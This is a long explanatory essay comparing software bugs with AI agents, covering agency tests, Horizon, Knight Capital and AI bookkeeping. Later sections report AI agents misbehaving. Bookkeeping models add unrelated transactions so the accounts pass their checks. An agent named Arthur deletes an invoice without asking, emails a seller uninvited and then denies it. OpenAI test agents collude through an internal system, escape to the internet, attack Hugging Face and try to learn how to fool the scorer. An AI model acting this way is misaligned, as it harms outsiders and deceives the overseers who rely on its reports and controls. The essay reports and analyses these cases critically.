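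A falling stone is a device. Saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case. The rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting", so the probability that it is an agent should be near one half.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game go, is a clearer case. It includes a trained network that can choose good moves without searching ahead. A device description of this network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but saying that the network wants to win at go takes only a few words.

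Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, the method classified it as a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 900 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. The triangle also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum 36, so a system can have a goal and still pursue it badly.

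A calculator would probably count as a device on this test. A device description of its multiplication gives the procedure for multiplying. An agent description has to define a correct product, which takes about as much space as the procedure, and also state that the calculator's goal is to display it, so it is probably a little longer. If it were 5 bits longer and both descriptions predicted the same answers, the odds would be 32 to 1 that the calculator is a device.

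Under the test, the payroll program's errors also count differently from the clerk's. An agent description allows for occasional random mistakes, such as the clerk's 30. The program's bug underpays anyone whose shift runs past midnight, every month. A device description that includes the faulty rule predicts each of these payslips exactly. If we instead describe the program as an agent that wants to pay people correctly, we have to explain them as a long series of random mistakes. A systematic bug is therefore evidence that we are dealing with a device.

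### Would it adapt?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this test considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything trying to stop it, so the test might classify the rock as an agent. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, the rock isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

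Their main example is a mouse standing between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way from its choice. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it tries to go right, and 0.30 if it tries to go left.

An experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse enough attempts to learn this. A mouse that wants the cheese will start heading left. The experimenter could also leave the cheese mostly on the right and make the floor so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three-quarters of the time. It would then do best to head away from the cheese.

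Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for working out from such experiments which parts of a situation are decisions and which are goals. To tell a goal from a means, the experimenter can cut the link between them. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, changing the ice would not change its choice, so its position was only a means.

The thermostat on its own fails this test. If somebody changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They conclude that simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

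A calculator should get the same result. If a fault in the display makes every 3 look like an 8, the calculator keeps sending the display the same signals. Engineers would have corrected for the fault if they had known about it, so only the calculator and the engineers together could pass.

The test also distinguishes the payroll program from the clerk, even in a month when both get every payslip right. Suppose the bank starts reading payments in cents instead of dollars. The program still sends 950 for an employee who is owed $950, and the employee receives $9.50. A clerk who had heard about the change would send 95,000.

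Trained systems can also fail to count as agents. Kenton and colleagues count the process of training a system by reward as an agent, but generally not the finished system, because it usually wouldn't adapt its behaviour unless somebody retrained it. Some newer systems are probably exceptions. GPT-6 Astra worked out what its actions did in unfamiliar games by playing them, which looks very like the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues had in mind.

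Their result depends on what the experimenter includes in the model. We find an agent only if we include the thermostat's designers. McCarthy noticed a similar problem in 1979. He imagined two ski instructors arguing about whether a pupil would have stayed upright if he had bent his knees. He thought they could settle it because they shared a theory of skiing, and that claims about what would have happened often have a definite meaning only within a shared theory.

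Other researchers have continued this work. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) looks for a consistent way to interpret a machine as solving a decision problem in which it can't observe everything. How the machine came about plays no part in this interpretation, so a thermostat could not get credit for its designers' ability to adapt. But even a machine with no outputs can count as acting, though only within the interpretation. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition from *Discovering Agents* under the name "functional agency". It also notes that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to human beings.

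### Who deserves the credit

If a thermostat has a goal only in combination with its designers, perhaps they should share the credit when it succeeds. Floridi and colleagues argue that software can't malfunction, and they blame the designers for every fault that isn't in the hardware. It would be unfair to blame programmers for the 12 payslips that the bug spoiled and give them no credit for the ones that came out right. We might then say that the clerk was competing with the programmers, who had done most of her job in advance, rather than with the program.

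But the clerk didn't invent the overtime rule either, so if using someone else's rule meant losing the credit, she would get hardly any. The programmers also couldn't have produced 1,000 payslips by hand overnight, and would probably have made more mistakes than she did trying. The program contributes speed and consistency, even though other people chose its rules.

The clerk deserves more credit than the program for a different reason. She adjusts what she does when the situation calls for it, as she did when the overtime rule changed. To judge who is good at adapting payroll to new circumstances, we should compare the clerk with the program and its programmers together.

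Even then, the programmers can't take all the remaining credit. If de Haas and Houkes are right that nobody completely controls what software does, nobody can take full credit for its successes. Other people wrote the tools that turned the programmers' code into a working program, and somebody at the firm has to enter the hours correctly.

In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, Sutton (2001) complained that researchers praised complex systems that worked well mainly because their designers had understood one particular problem. He thought the aim of AI was to hand responsibility for decisions to the system itself. A payroll program can be excellent engineering without contributing to that aim.

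Trained systems come closer to what Sutton wanted. Nobody wrote down the moves that AlphaGo's network plays, and its designers could not have played as well, so it makes little sense to say that they did its job in advance. They deserve credit for choosing the goal and the training method, but a piano teacher also chooses exercises, and we don't say that she gave her pupil's concert. Kenton and colleagues would still place the agency in the training process if the finished network can no longer adapt. That seems a poor reason to deny the network credit for its moves, since a pianist who has stopped learning new pieces still deserves credit for playing the old ones.

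The people who train a system can also be mistaken about which goal they gave it. One proposal to stop recommendation software from shifting people's opinions is to reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The software should then gain nothing by changing the user. But Kenton and colleagues point out that if the designers built that model from past users' clicks, its predictions already reflect how people's opinions change in response to what they see. A change in how people react would then change what the software recommends, so by the adaptation test it may still be trying to influence them.

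Training also makes bugs harder to identify. Suppose the firm replaces its payroll program with one trained on the old program's payslips. The new program will probably learn to start overtime at 40 hours and to drop the last hour of a night shift, because the old program did both. If we measure how closely it matches those payslips, it could score almost 1,000. An engineer wouldn't find a faulty line of code, and if the firm had never written down what the new program should do, there might be no clear specification to check it against. The program would still underpay the same 212 employees, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it had a bug.

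## Whether buggy software really outperforms people

Whether conventional software, bugs included, does its assigned jobs better than people depends partly on how many mistakes each makes. Software should do best at arithmetic, because everyone agrees on the right answers.

### The Pentium division fault

In June 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed that his computer had miscalculated a sum involving prime numbers. He spent months ruling out other causes before he blamed the processor, Intel's new Pentium. The chip divided by looking up part of the answer in a built-in table at each step, and Intel had left five entries out of the table. This was a hardware fault, but it behaved like a software bug because every chip of that design had the same faulty table. Most divisions never used the missing entries, but those that did could go wrong as early as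 the fourth decimal place. For 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, the Pentium gave 1.3337 instead of 1.3338.

Intel estimated that the chip would get about one in 9 billion random divisions wrong. It assumed that a typical spreadsheet user did roughly a thousand divisions a day, and concluded that such a person would meet the fault once in 27,000 years. IBM, which stopped shipping computers with the chip in December, argued that the numbers people really put in spreadsheets triggered the fault about once in 100 million divisions. It said a heavy user might do more than four million divisions a day, and so get a wrong answer about every 24 days. Both companies had something to gain, since Intel was defending its product and IBM was helping to develop a rival chip. They disagreed mostly about how much people use their computers, because IBM assumed an error rate 90 times as high as Intel's but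 over 4,000 times as many divisions.

Intel at first replaced the chip only for customers who could show they needed accurate division. After an outcry, it offered a new one to anyone who asked and took a $475 million charge.

People make mistakes far more often than the faulty Pentium did. Garza and colleagues pooled published error rates from clinical research in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*. When one person typed in the data once, about 0.29 per cent of entries, or one in 345, were wrong. When two people typed in the same data and somebody resolved the differences, the rate fell to 0.14 per cent. The comparison favours people, because copying a number is much easier than dividing one long number by another. Even so, at the 0.29 per cent rate a person would make about 290,000 mistakes in 100 million operations, while the Pentium would make one by IBM's pessimistic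 estimate.

Human mistakes are easier to catch by repeating the work. Someone who makes a mistake in long division will probably get a different answer the second time. A faulty Pentium gave the same wrong answer every time, as did other Pentiums with the same flaw, so Nicely needed a different kind of processor to confirm his suspicion.

### Who makes the mistakes in a spreadsheet

Spreadsheet programs have had arithmetic faults of their own, though rarely. Microsoft's Excel 2007 displayed the product of 850 and 77.1 as 100,000 instead of 65,535. Microsoft explained that Excel had calculated the right answer but displayed it wrongly, and that only 12 of the roughly 9 quintillion numbers Excel could store caused the problem.

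The people who write spreadsheet formulas do much worse. *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (1998, revised 2008) reported that audits since 1995 had found errors in 88 per cent of 113 spreadsheets in actual use. Its author, Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii, who has collected studies of these mistakes for decades, concluded that even careful developers get at least 1 per cent of formulas wrong.

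Even at a rate of 1 per cent, errors are likely in a large spreadsheet, which can contain hundreds of formulas. If each of 200 formulas has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. About 87 per cent of such spreadsheets would therefore contain at least one error, which is close to what the auditors found. Not every error matters, since a wrong formula may only affect a total that nobody reads.

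People are also poor judges of their own spreadsheets. In a 1987 experiment, Polly Brown and John Gould of IBM asked nine experienced users to build three spreadsheets each. The users were quite confident in their work, but 44 per cent of the spreadsheets contained mistakes in the formulas.

In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student in Massachusetts, found a well-known example in a study of public debt by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. A formula that should have averaged growth across 20 countries left out five of them. Excel averaged the remaining cells correctly. (Herndon and his co-authors found that this lowered the average by only 0.3 percentage points, and that the economists' other choices about the data mattered more.)

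A spreadsheet formula is a rule that a person wrote, so a finished spreadsheet is also conventional software, and its mistakes count as software bugs. It is usually written by an amateur and hardly tested. Excel adds up a column far more reliably than any clerk, but a budget built in it probably contains a mistake. The same person would probably have done no better on paper, because they would have misunderstood the problem in the same way and made addition errors as well.

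### Horizon

The worst documented failure of accounting software began in September 1999, when the British Post Office started installing Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Most branches were small businesses run by subpostmasters, who had to account to the Post Office for the cash and stock that Horizon recorded. Peter Fraser, the High Court judge who later tried the subpostmasters' case against the Post Office, wrote in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019) that Horizon was very complex and handled about 6 million transactions a day, but that most of its calculation was simple addition.

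Accountants have used double-entry bookkeeping to catch mistakes since the fourteenth century. Each transaction has two sides that cancel out. When a branch sells a book of stamps for £8.40, its cash goes up by £8.40 and its stock goes down by the same amount. If someone records only one side, the books no longer balance, and the bookkeeper can find the mistake from the books alone. But if a program records the whole sale twice, the books still balance. They show £8.40 more cash than the branch has, and nobody can discover this without counting the money in the till.

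A Horizon bug had a similar effect in 2015. A subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a transfer of £8,000 to an outreach branch when the screen failed to close, and each further press of Enter recorded the transfer again. Horizon counted £32,000, which left her with a false shortfall of £24,000. The judge's list of faults, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), has 29 entries. At least five had no effect on branch accounts. Some of the others lasted only a few months, but the judge found that one had affected branches from 2000 to 2010. One entry covers bugs that Fujitsu introduced while fixing earlier ones.

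In the first volume of its report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that weren't real. Subpostmasters began complaining almost as soon as they had the system. Senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that Horizon could go wrong, but the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate." It made subpostmasters pay for the supposed losses, and until 2013 it used Horizon's figures to prosecute many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

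Figures for the prosecutions vary. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that prosecutors charged about 1,000 people, of whom only 50 to 60 escaped conviction and 236 went to prison. *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* (Rowe) reports that more than 700 branch managers were convicted, probably because that figure excludes cases brought by other prosecutors. Thousands more people paid money they didn't owe. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports that the inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

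About 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office as a group. It settled for £58 million in 2019, most of which went on legal fees. Days later, Fraser found in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd (No 6: Horizon Issues)* (2019) that Horizon's bugs could create false shortfalls. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat", the Law Gazette reported. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's records without the subpostmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024. By the autumn of 2025, the Post Office and the government had paid over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people, according to the Post Office's chair, Railton, in *We apologise unreservedly*.

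Williams had hoped to finish his report in December 2025, but he first had to let the people he planned to criticise respond, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026). The remaining volumes, in which he should say who was to blame, had still not appeared in late 2026. By then the police were focusing on 15 suspects but had not yet sent files to prosecutors for a decision on charges.

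### The presumption that computers work

English law made it easier to convict the subpostmasters. Until 2000, anyone using computer records as evidence in a criminal case had to prove that the computer had been working properly. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that this became difficult as computer evidence grew more common. Parliament repealed the rule, and since then courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which asked for views on changing the law, sums up the presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. Subpostmasters could hardly do that, because the Post Office and Fujitsu had the records of the bugs.

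The presumption was still in force in March 2026, when a speaker in a House of Lords debate called it an absurdity and peers discussed changing court procedure to deal with it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, it emerged in August 2025 that the courts service had covered up a bug in its own software that made evidence disappear or seem to disappear.

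A computer can be right nearly all the time and still be wrong in many of the cases that reach court, so its overall reliability is not enough reason to presume that it is right in those cases. Suppose that each month a bug creates a large false shortfall in one branch out of 20,000, and a thief creates a real one in another. Bugs then don't affect 99.995 per cent of branches. Yet if the court knows only that a branch has a large shortfall, the chance that somebody stole the money is one half. The court needs other evidence, such as money in the subpostmaster's bank account that he can't explain.

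Horizon may well have made fewer mistakes than the paper accounts it replaced, but it is hard to say, because the trial was about Horizon's faults and nobody measured the faults in the paper accounts. If Horizon had got only one transaction in 100 million wrong, it would have been far more accurate than any clerk, but at 6 million transactions a day it would still have made about 22 mistakes a year, or around 300 between 2000 and 2013. A subpostmaster with paper accounts could also check her own entries for the mistake, but with Horizon she depended on a company that told her there wasn't one.

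Horizon is therefore weak evidence that people keep accounts more accurately than software does. It is much stronger evidence that treating software's average accuracy as proof can do harm. The subpostmasters noticed that the results were absurd, but the Post Office chose to trust the software's figures.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The Horizon scandal took years to unfold, but fast software can do enormous damage before anyone understands what is happening. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, began using new code in the program that split up customers' orders and sent them to stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

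A technician had copied the new code to seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting switched Power Peg back on. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending small orders once they added up to what the customer wanted. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count, and it hadn't tested Power Peg since, so the server kept sending orders.

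Knight's trading software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, and the company lost over $460 million. A clerk making the same mistake by hand, entering an order every ten seconds, would have made 270 trades in that time, and a colleague might have questioned them.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this, because an internal system sent them 97 emails before the market opened that mentioned Power Peg and an error. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After trading started, the staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but this switched on Power Peg there too and made the losses worse.

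The number of mistakes is a poor measure of a failure like this. Suppose a clerk makes 100 mistakes a year that cost $50 each, while a program works perfectly for nine years and then wrongly pays out $1 million in the tenth. Over the ten years, the clerk's 1,000 mistakes cost the firm $50,000, and the program's single mistake costs twenty times as much. If a limit had stopped the program after $10,000, it would have cost less than the clerk. The SEC fined Knight $12 million largely because it lacked controls of this kind. Whether fast software outperforms people can therefore depend on the safeguards its owners have set up outside the software for when it goes wrong.

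### AI agents as bookkeepers

Bugs in conventional software come from rules that somebody wrote or forgot to delete. Firms are now trying AI agents, which are language models that can use other programs to carry out tasks. These agents make different kinds of mistakes. In 2025 Penrose, a New York company, tested leading models on a year of financial records from a real software business with millions of dollars in revenue. The models had to close the books each month, which means checking and correcting the accounts until they match the bank statements and other records. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that after the first month the best models' balances were usually within 1 per cent of human accountants'.

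They got worse as the year went on, because each month started from the previous month's mistakes. By the end, Penrose found balances that were more than 15 per cent out. Some models also added unrelated transactions to make the accounts pass their checks. A human bookkeeper who did this would be committing something close to fraud, and a conventional program would have reported that the figures didn't match.

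The models Penrose tested are now old, and scores in newer tests vary widely by task. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tested 19 models on 101 tasks. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* puts the best score at 77.3 per cent. DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* puts it at 66.0 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gives 19.8 per cent for GPT-4, released in 2023. The test covers eight areas with only 12 or 13 questions in each, so one question changes a model's score in an area by about eight points. ERP News reports that models scored over 90 per cent on classifying transactions and writing journal entries, but much lower on complex work such as the month-end close.

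Classifying transactions takes some judgement, since a payment to a hotel could be travel, training or a personal holiday. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* compared AI models with outsourced accountants on the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses, and independent accountants decided the right answers. Digits also sells accounting software, and its own product came top in its tests, so its claim needs independent confirmation. But it did measure people on the same task, which DualEntry's percentages don't. A score of 77 per cent is far from perfect but might still be better than a tired bookkeeper's. *AuditBench*, a test of how well language models find errors in financial statements, notes that human auditors frequently miss them.

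Aaron Harris, the chief technology officer of the accounting software company Sage, described a less formal experiment in Accounting Today's *Rogue agents*. He built an agent called Arthur and had it keep a fictional company's books in a plain spreadsheet, to see whether its reasoning could make up for the lack of real accounting software's structure. When two invoices for the same amount arrived from one supplier on the same day, Arthur decided that they were duplicates and deleted one without asking. Later, with access to Harris's inbox, it decided that he wouldn't be home for a delivery and emailed the seller to rearrange it. Arthur denied sending the email when Harris asked about it, and Harris deleted the agent.

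As Harris says, Arthur was right to be suspicious of the invoices. A simple accounting program might have posted both without a warning. But real accounting software would have made the deletion harder. Fraser's technical appendix explains that a database can enforce rules about what it stores, such as requiring every invoice to have a customer. If another program attempts a change that breaks a rule, the database rejects the whole change. An ordinary spreadsheet has few such rules unless someone adds them. Harris's conclusion is plausible, though it suits his company, which sells the structure that Arthur lacked.

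Mistakes like Arthur's are also hard to correct for good, because there may be no faulty line of code to change. Jason Bradley of Caseware, which makes auditing software, gave an agent extra written instructions for preparing financial statements and tested it before and after. Its score on basic classification rose from 71 to 100 per cent, but its score on defining simple concepts fell from 86 to 76. He now looks for tasks the agent has got worse at instead of relying on its average score.

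### A person alone and a person with software

Accounting software and AI agents have nearly opposite weaknesses. Accounting software adds correctly but accepts an impossible timesheet unless a programmer wrote a check for it. An AI agent can detect that the hours are impossible, but it may then change them without asking. A clerk would ask about the hours, but is also the most likely of the three to mistype them.

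Firms rarely have to choose between people and software, because the two do the work together. Ellen Choi, who runs an accounting consultancy, let an AI assistant monitor her firm's sales but gave it no power to act. It mistook a client's legitimate purchases for duplicate payments and recommended refunding thousands of dollars. Choi could see that the purchases were genuine and made no refund. The assistant would have issued the refund if it had been acting alone, but using it still saved her from having to go through the sales herself.

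But a person's presence alone doesn't improve the result. Knight had staff on duty throughout the 45-minute failure, and the people who wrote the spreadsheets in Panko's audits could have checked them. The subpostmasters did check Horizon's figures but had no power to correct them. People catch software's mistakes when they can see what it has done, have an independent way to check it, and can stop it.

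The evidence strongly supports the claim that software outperforms people at division, since even a faulty Pentium was a better calculator than a person. The evidence is weaker for keeping a firm's accounts. A bookkeeper with software probably does better than one with a ledger, because the program does the arithmetic and she can question the results, but nobody has shown that the program would do better without her.

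## Whether earlier software is a precedent for AI

Whether the precedent argument works depends on what someone means by calling AI unprecedented, because the word could stand for any of four claims.

1. Machines have never outperformed people before.
2. Machines have never pursued a badly stated goal before.
3. No machine has ever done these things across many different domains.
4. No machine has ever acted against people's attempts to correct it.

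Earlier computers already outperformed people at some tasks, and even a faulty Pentium divides better than anyone can. Earlier software also pursued badly stated goals, as a payroll program with an out-of-date overtime threshold does and as the social media software that Russell describes did. Systems trained by reward have a version of this problem called reward hacking, in which they earn reward in ways their designers didn't intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls an example from about a decade earlier, in which a program that was supposed to win a boat race kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the course.

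The claims about breadth and correction are harder to dismiss. Conventional programs together outperform people at a great many things, but no single program does. Most programs also do nothing to stop people from correcting them. The resistance to correcting Horizon's accounts came from the Post Office and Fujitsu rather than from the software.

People who call something unprecedented often don't say which of the four senses they mean. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) quotes both companies calling the attack unprecedented. Software had escaped its author's control before, so if the companies were right, the attack must have been unprecedented in some other way.

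### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI is continuous with earlier technology. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal but remained tools. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

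Narayanan and Kapoor would like people to rely less on the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence and more on capability and power, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his blog. Capability is roughly what a system can do, and power is its ability to change the world. A program might be better than any person at working out how to run a power station, but if it can only print advice, the power to change anything stays with the engineer at the controls.

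This matters to the debate, Kalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, because people who fear superintelligence expect more capable systems to become more powerful almost automatically, while Narayanan and Kapoor deny that capability has to lead to power. The first group therefore asks how to keep control of such systems. Narayanan and Kapoor look to institutions, incentives and regulation to keep capable systems from gaining power.

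The idea that software has only the power people give it fits conventional software well, since a calculator doesn't gain power by being good at arithmetic. It fits less well when the capability is itself a way of getting power. A system that is very good at breaking into computers can obtain access that nobody gave it. To keep it harmless, its owners have to prevent it from taking power as well as decide not to give it any.

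Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will leave people far behind in most of the domains that matter. Computers did so in chess because human limitations there are severe. But they think most of the remaining error in election forecasting comes from chance, and that trained people are already close to the best anyone could do. They may be right about elections, but a few domains with more room for improvement, perhaps including computer security, could be enough to cause trouble. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks, though later accounts describe an attack that lasted several days.

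*AI as Normal Technology* is less reassuring than its title suggests. A companion piece from September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that cars and social media also had social effects nobody foresaw. Some readers think "normal" is the wrong word. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe a future where chief executives can leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. An AI that could make those decisions would have a wider range of abilities than any earlier program. Narayanan could answer that the technology is still normal because a person remains in charge, but an executive who accepts the AI's advice on everything important has little real control.

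### Testing, and what it missed

The economist Robin Hanson expects continuity for a different reason. In reply to people who fear that an AI system might suddenly turn on its owners, he pointed out that owners thoroughly test nearly all computer systems to make sure they work as intended wherever they are used. He saw no reason why owners would treat AI differently.

Critics replied that owners don't test existing software nearly as well as he assumes, and cited Heartbleed and Log4Shell. Heartbleed was a fault in OpenSSL, the free software that much of the internet used for encryption. OpenSSL didn't check whether certain requests asked for more data than they should, so an attacker could make a server send back whatever was in its memory, including passwords. The fault went unnoticed for about two years, until 2014. Log4Shell was a fault in Log4j, a free tool that other programs use to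 record what they do. It went undiscovered for more than seven years and over a dozen versions, until 2021, and criminals then used it to hold governments' data to ransom. Only one or two people had been maintaining OpenSSL, so widely used software may get less testing than the software of a single bank.

Heartbleed was a bug in the strict sense, because nobody intended servers to leak the contents of their memory. Log4Shell came from a feature that programmers had added on purpose, which let logged text cause a program to fetch code from elsewhere. Testing the program against its specification wouldn't have caught this vulnerability.

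The critics are right about testing, but their examples also support Hanson, because they show that people can cope with much worse testing than he described. Both faults affected a large part of the internet, yet engineers wrote repairs quickly once they knew about the faults, and the faulty software did nothing to stop anyone from installing the repairs.

A bigger problem for Hanson's argument is that it relies on testing a system wherever its owners will use it. A payroll department can list most of the situations its program will have to handle, but nobody could do this for a language model that takes requests on almost any subject. Hanson also assumes that the test is safe. This is true of payroll software, which can print wrong payslips in a test without underpaying anyone, but the attack on Hugging Face took place during a test.

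### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), Morris only wanted to measure the size of the network, but within hours his program had reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet, and had slowed many of them to a halt.

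According to the appeals court in Morris's criminal case, the worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would protect their machines by making them answer yes, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check each computer, and the copies piled up.

Morris thought about sending out a second worm to stop the first, but by then he had lost control. Administrators and researchers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere, most of whom didn't know each other, took the program apart overnight and disconnected machines from the network.

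The worm is a clear precedent for software that spreads far beyond its author's intention. It is also a partial precedent for software that resists correction, because it erased traces of its activity and disguised itself as an ordinary program. But Morris had written it to do this, so once the researchers had worked out his code, they knew every technique the worm would ever use.

The Foundation's commentary uses the worm to argue for continuity between earlier software and AI. It applies Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident". Perrow wrote in 1984 that very complex systems will have accidents even under perfect management, and he thought this might be a reason to redesign or abandon some technologies. The commentary is more optimistic, arguing that an unintended accident can teach people to prepare for malicious attacks. The worm led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team,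 at Carnegie Mellon University.

The same history gives some reason to doubt the precedent. The new team started with four part-time workers, some with no background in security, and similar teams around the world took until about 2005 to form a working network. The commentary calls the events of 2026 "remarkably familiar" but says that this time nobody has the better part of two decades. If so, people will have less time to learn from the accident than they had after the worm, though the worm is still a good precedent for the accident itself.

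### Correcting code and correcting a trained system

The public has learned from forty years of bad experiences that software bugs can do serious harm and that engineers can fix them. Some people who worry about AI think the lesson about fixing bugs is misleading for trained systems.

If a payroll program underpays people around the new year, an engineer can usually reproduce the fault, because the same input gives the same result. She reads the code until she finds the rule that mishandles those weeks, and corrects it. She then adds a test, so anyone who accidentally reintroduces the fault will find out at once. If she does this for years, the program should have fewer and fewer bugs.

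A language model that reasons badly about dates has no single line of code that causes the mistake, because its behaviour comes mainly from its training data. One public collection of training text contains about 11 trillion words, which would take a person some 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Nobody can say which passages caused the mistake, so developers train the model on more examples of the correct behaviour and check whether the fault has gone. Their checks cover only the questions they thought to ask, and the fault may return when a question is worded slightly differently. Developers also can't specify in advance everything the model will be able to do, and users sometimes discover new abilities months after its release.

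This contrast is partly overstated. Conventional software that runs on many machines at once may fail in a way nobody can reproduce, and a repair can add new bugs, as some of Fujitsu's repairs to Horizon did. Developers of trained systems can sometimes work out roughly where a behaviour came from by reviewing what they rewarded.

But even when retraining a model works, it gives less assurance than repairing ordinary software. The engineer can explain why the payroll program will now pay people correctly in every week that crosses the new year, including weeks she never tested. Someone who has retrained a model can report only that it did well on the tests, and it may have got worse at something else, as Bradley's agent did when he gave it new instructions.

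Another objection is that most people are calm about AI mainly because they assume that people will always run the planet. On this view, their calm has little to do with bugs, and they would be just as calm if AI worked exactly like a spreadsheet. That may well be true, but it only explains why they aren't worried. Whether they should be worried depends partly on how well anyone can correct AI systems.

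### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face involved faults of both kinds. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well some of its models could break into computers. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off several of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these were impossible, though the test's designers hadn't realised it.

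Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave each other notes in an internal system OpenAI had provided for installing software, and they found a way from that system to the internet. OpenAI brought in three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Roughly 1,200 agents used the system as a message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Between 8 and 13 July they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

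All this effort was unnecessary even for the agents' own goal. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that the automated scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and Wijk and colleagues think this was the main motive for the attack. OpenAI's version never included that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening.

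OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Agents had begun leaving notes in the same system in May, and late that month one of its teams noticed an agent doing this. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, according to OpenAI's technical report, but they advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents used the system so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI then blocked the weaknesses it had found, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the system, which also wiped the notes. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found a different way to leave notes and another way to reach the internet.

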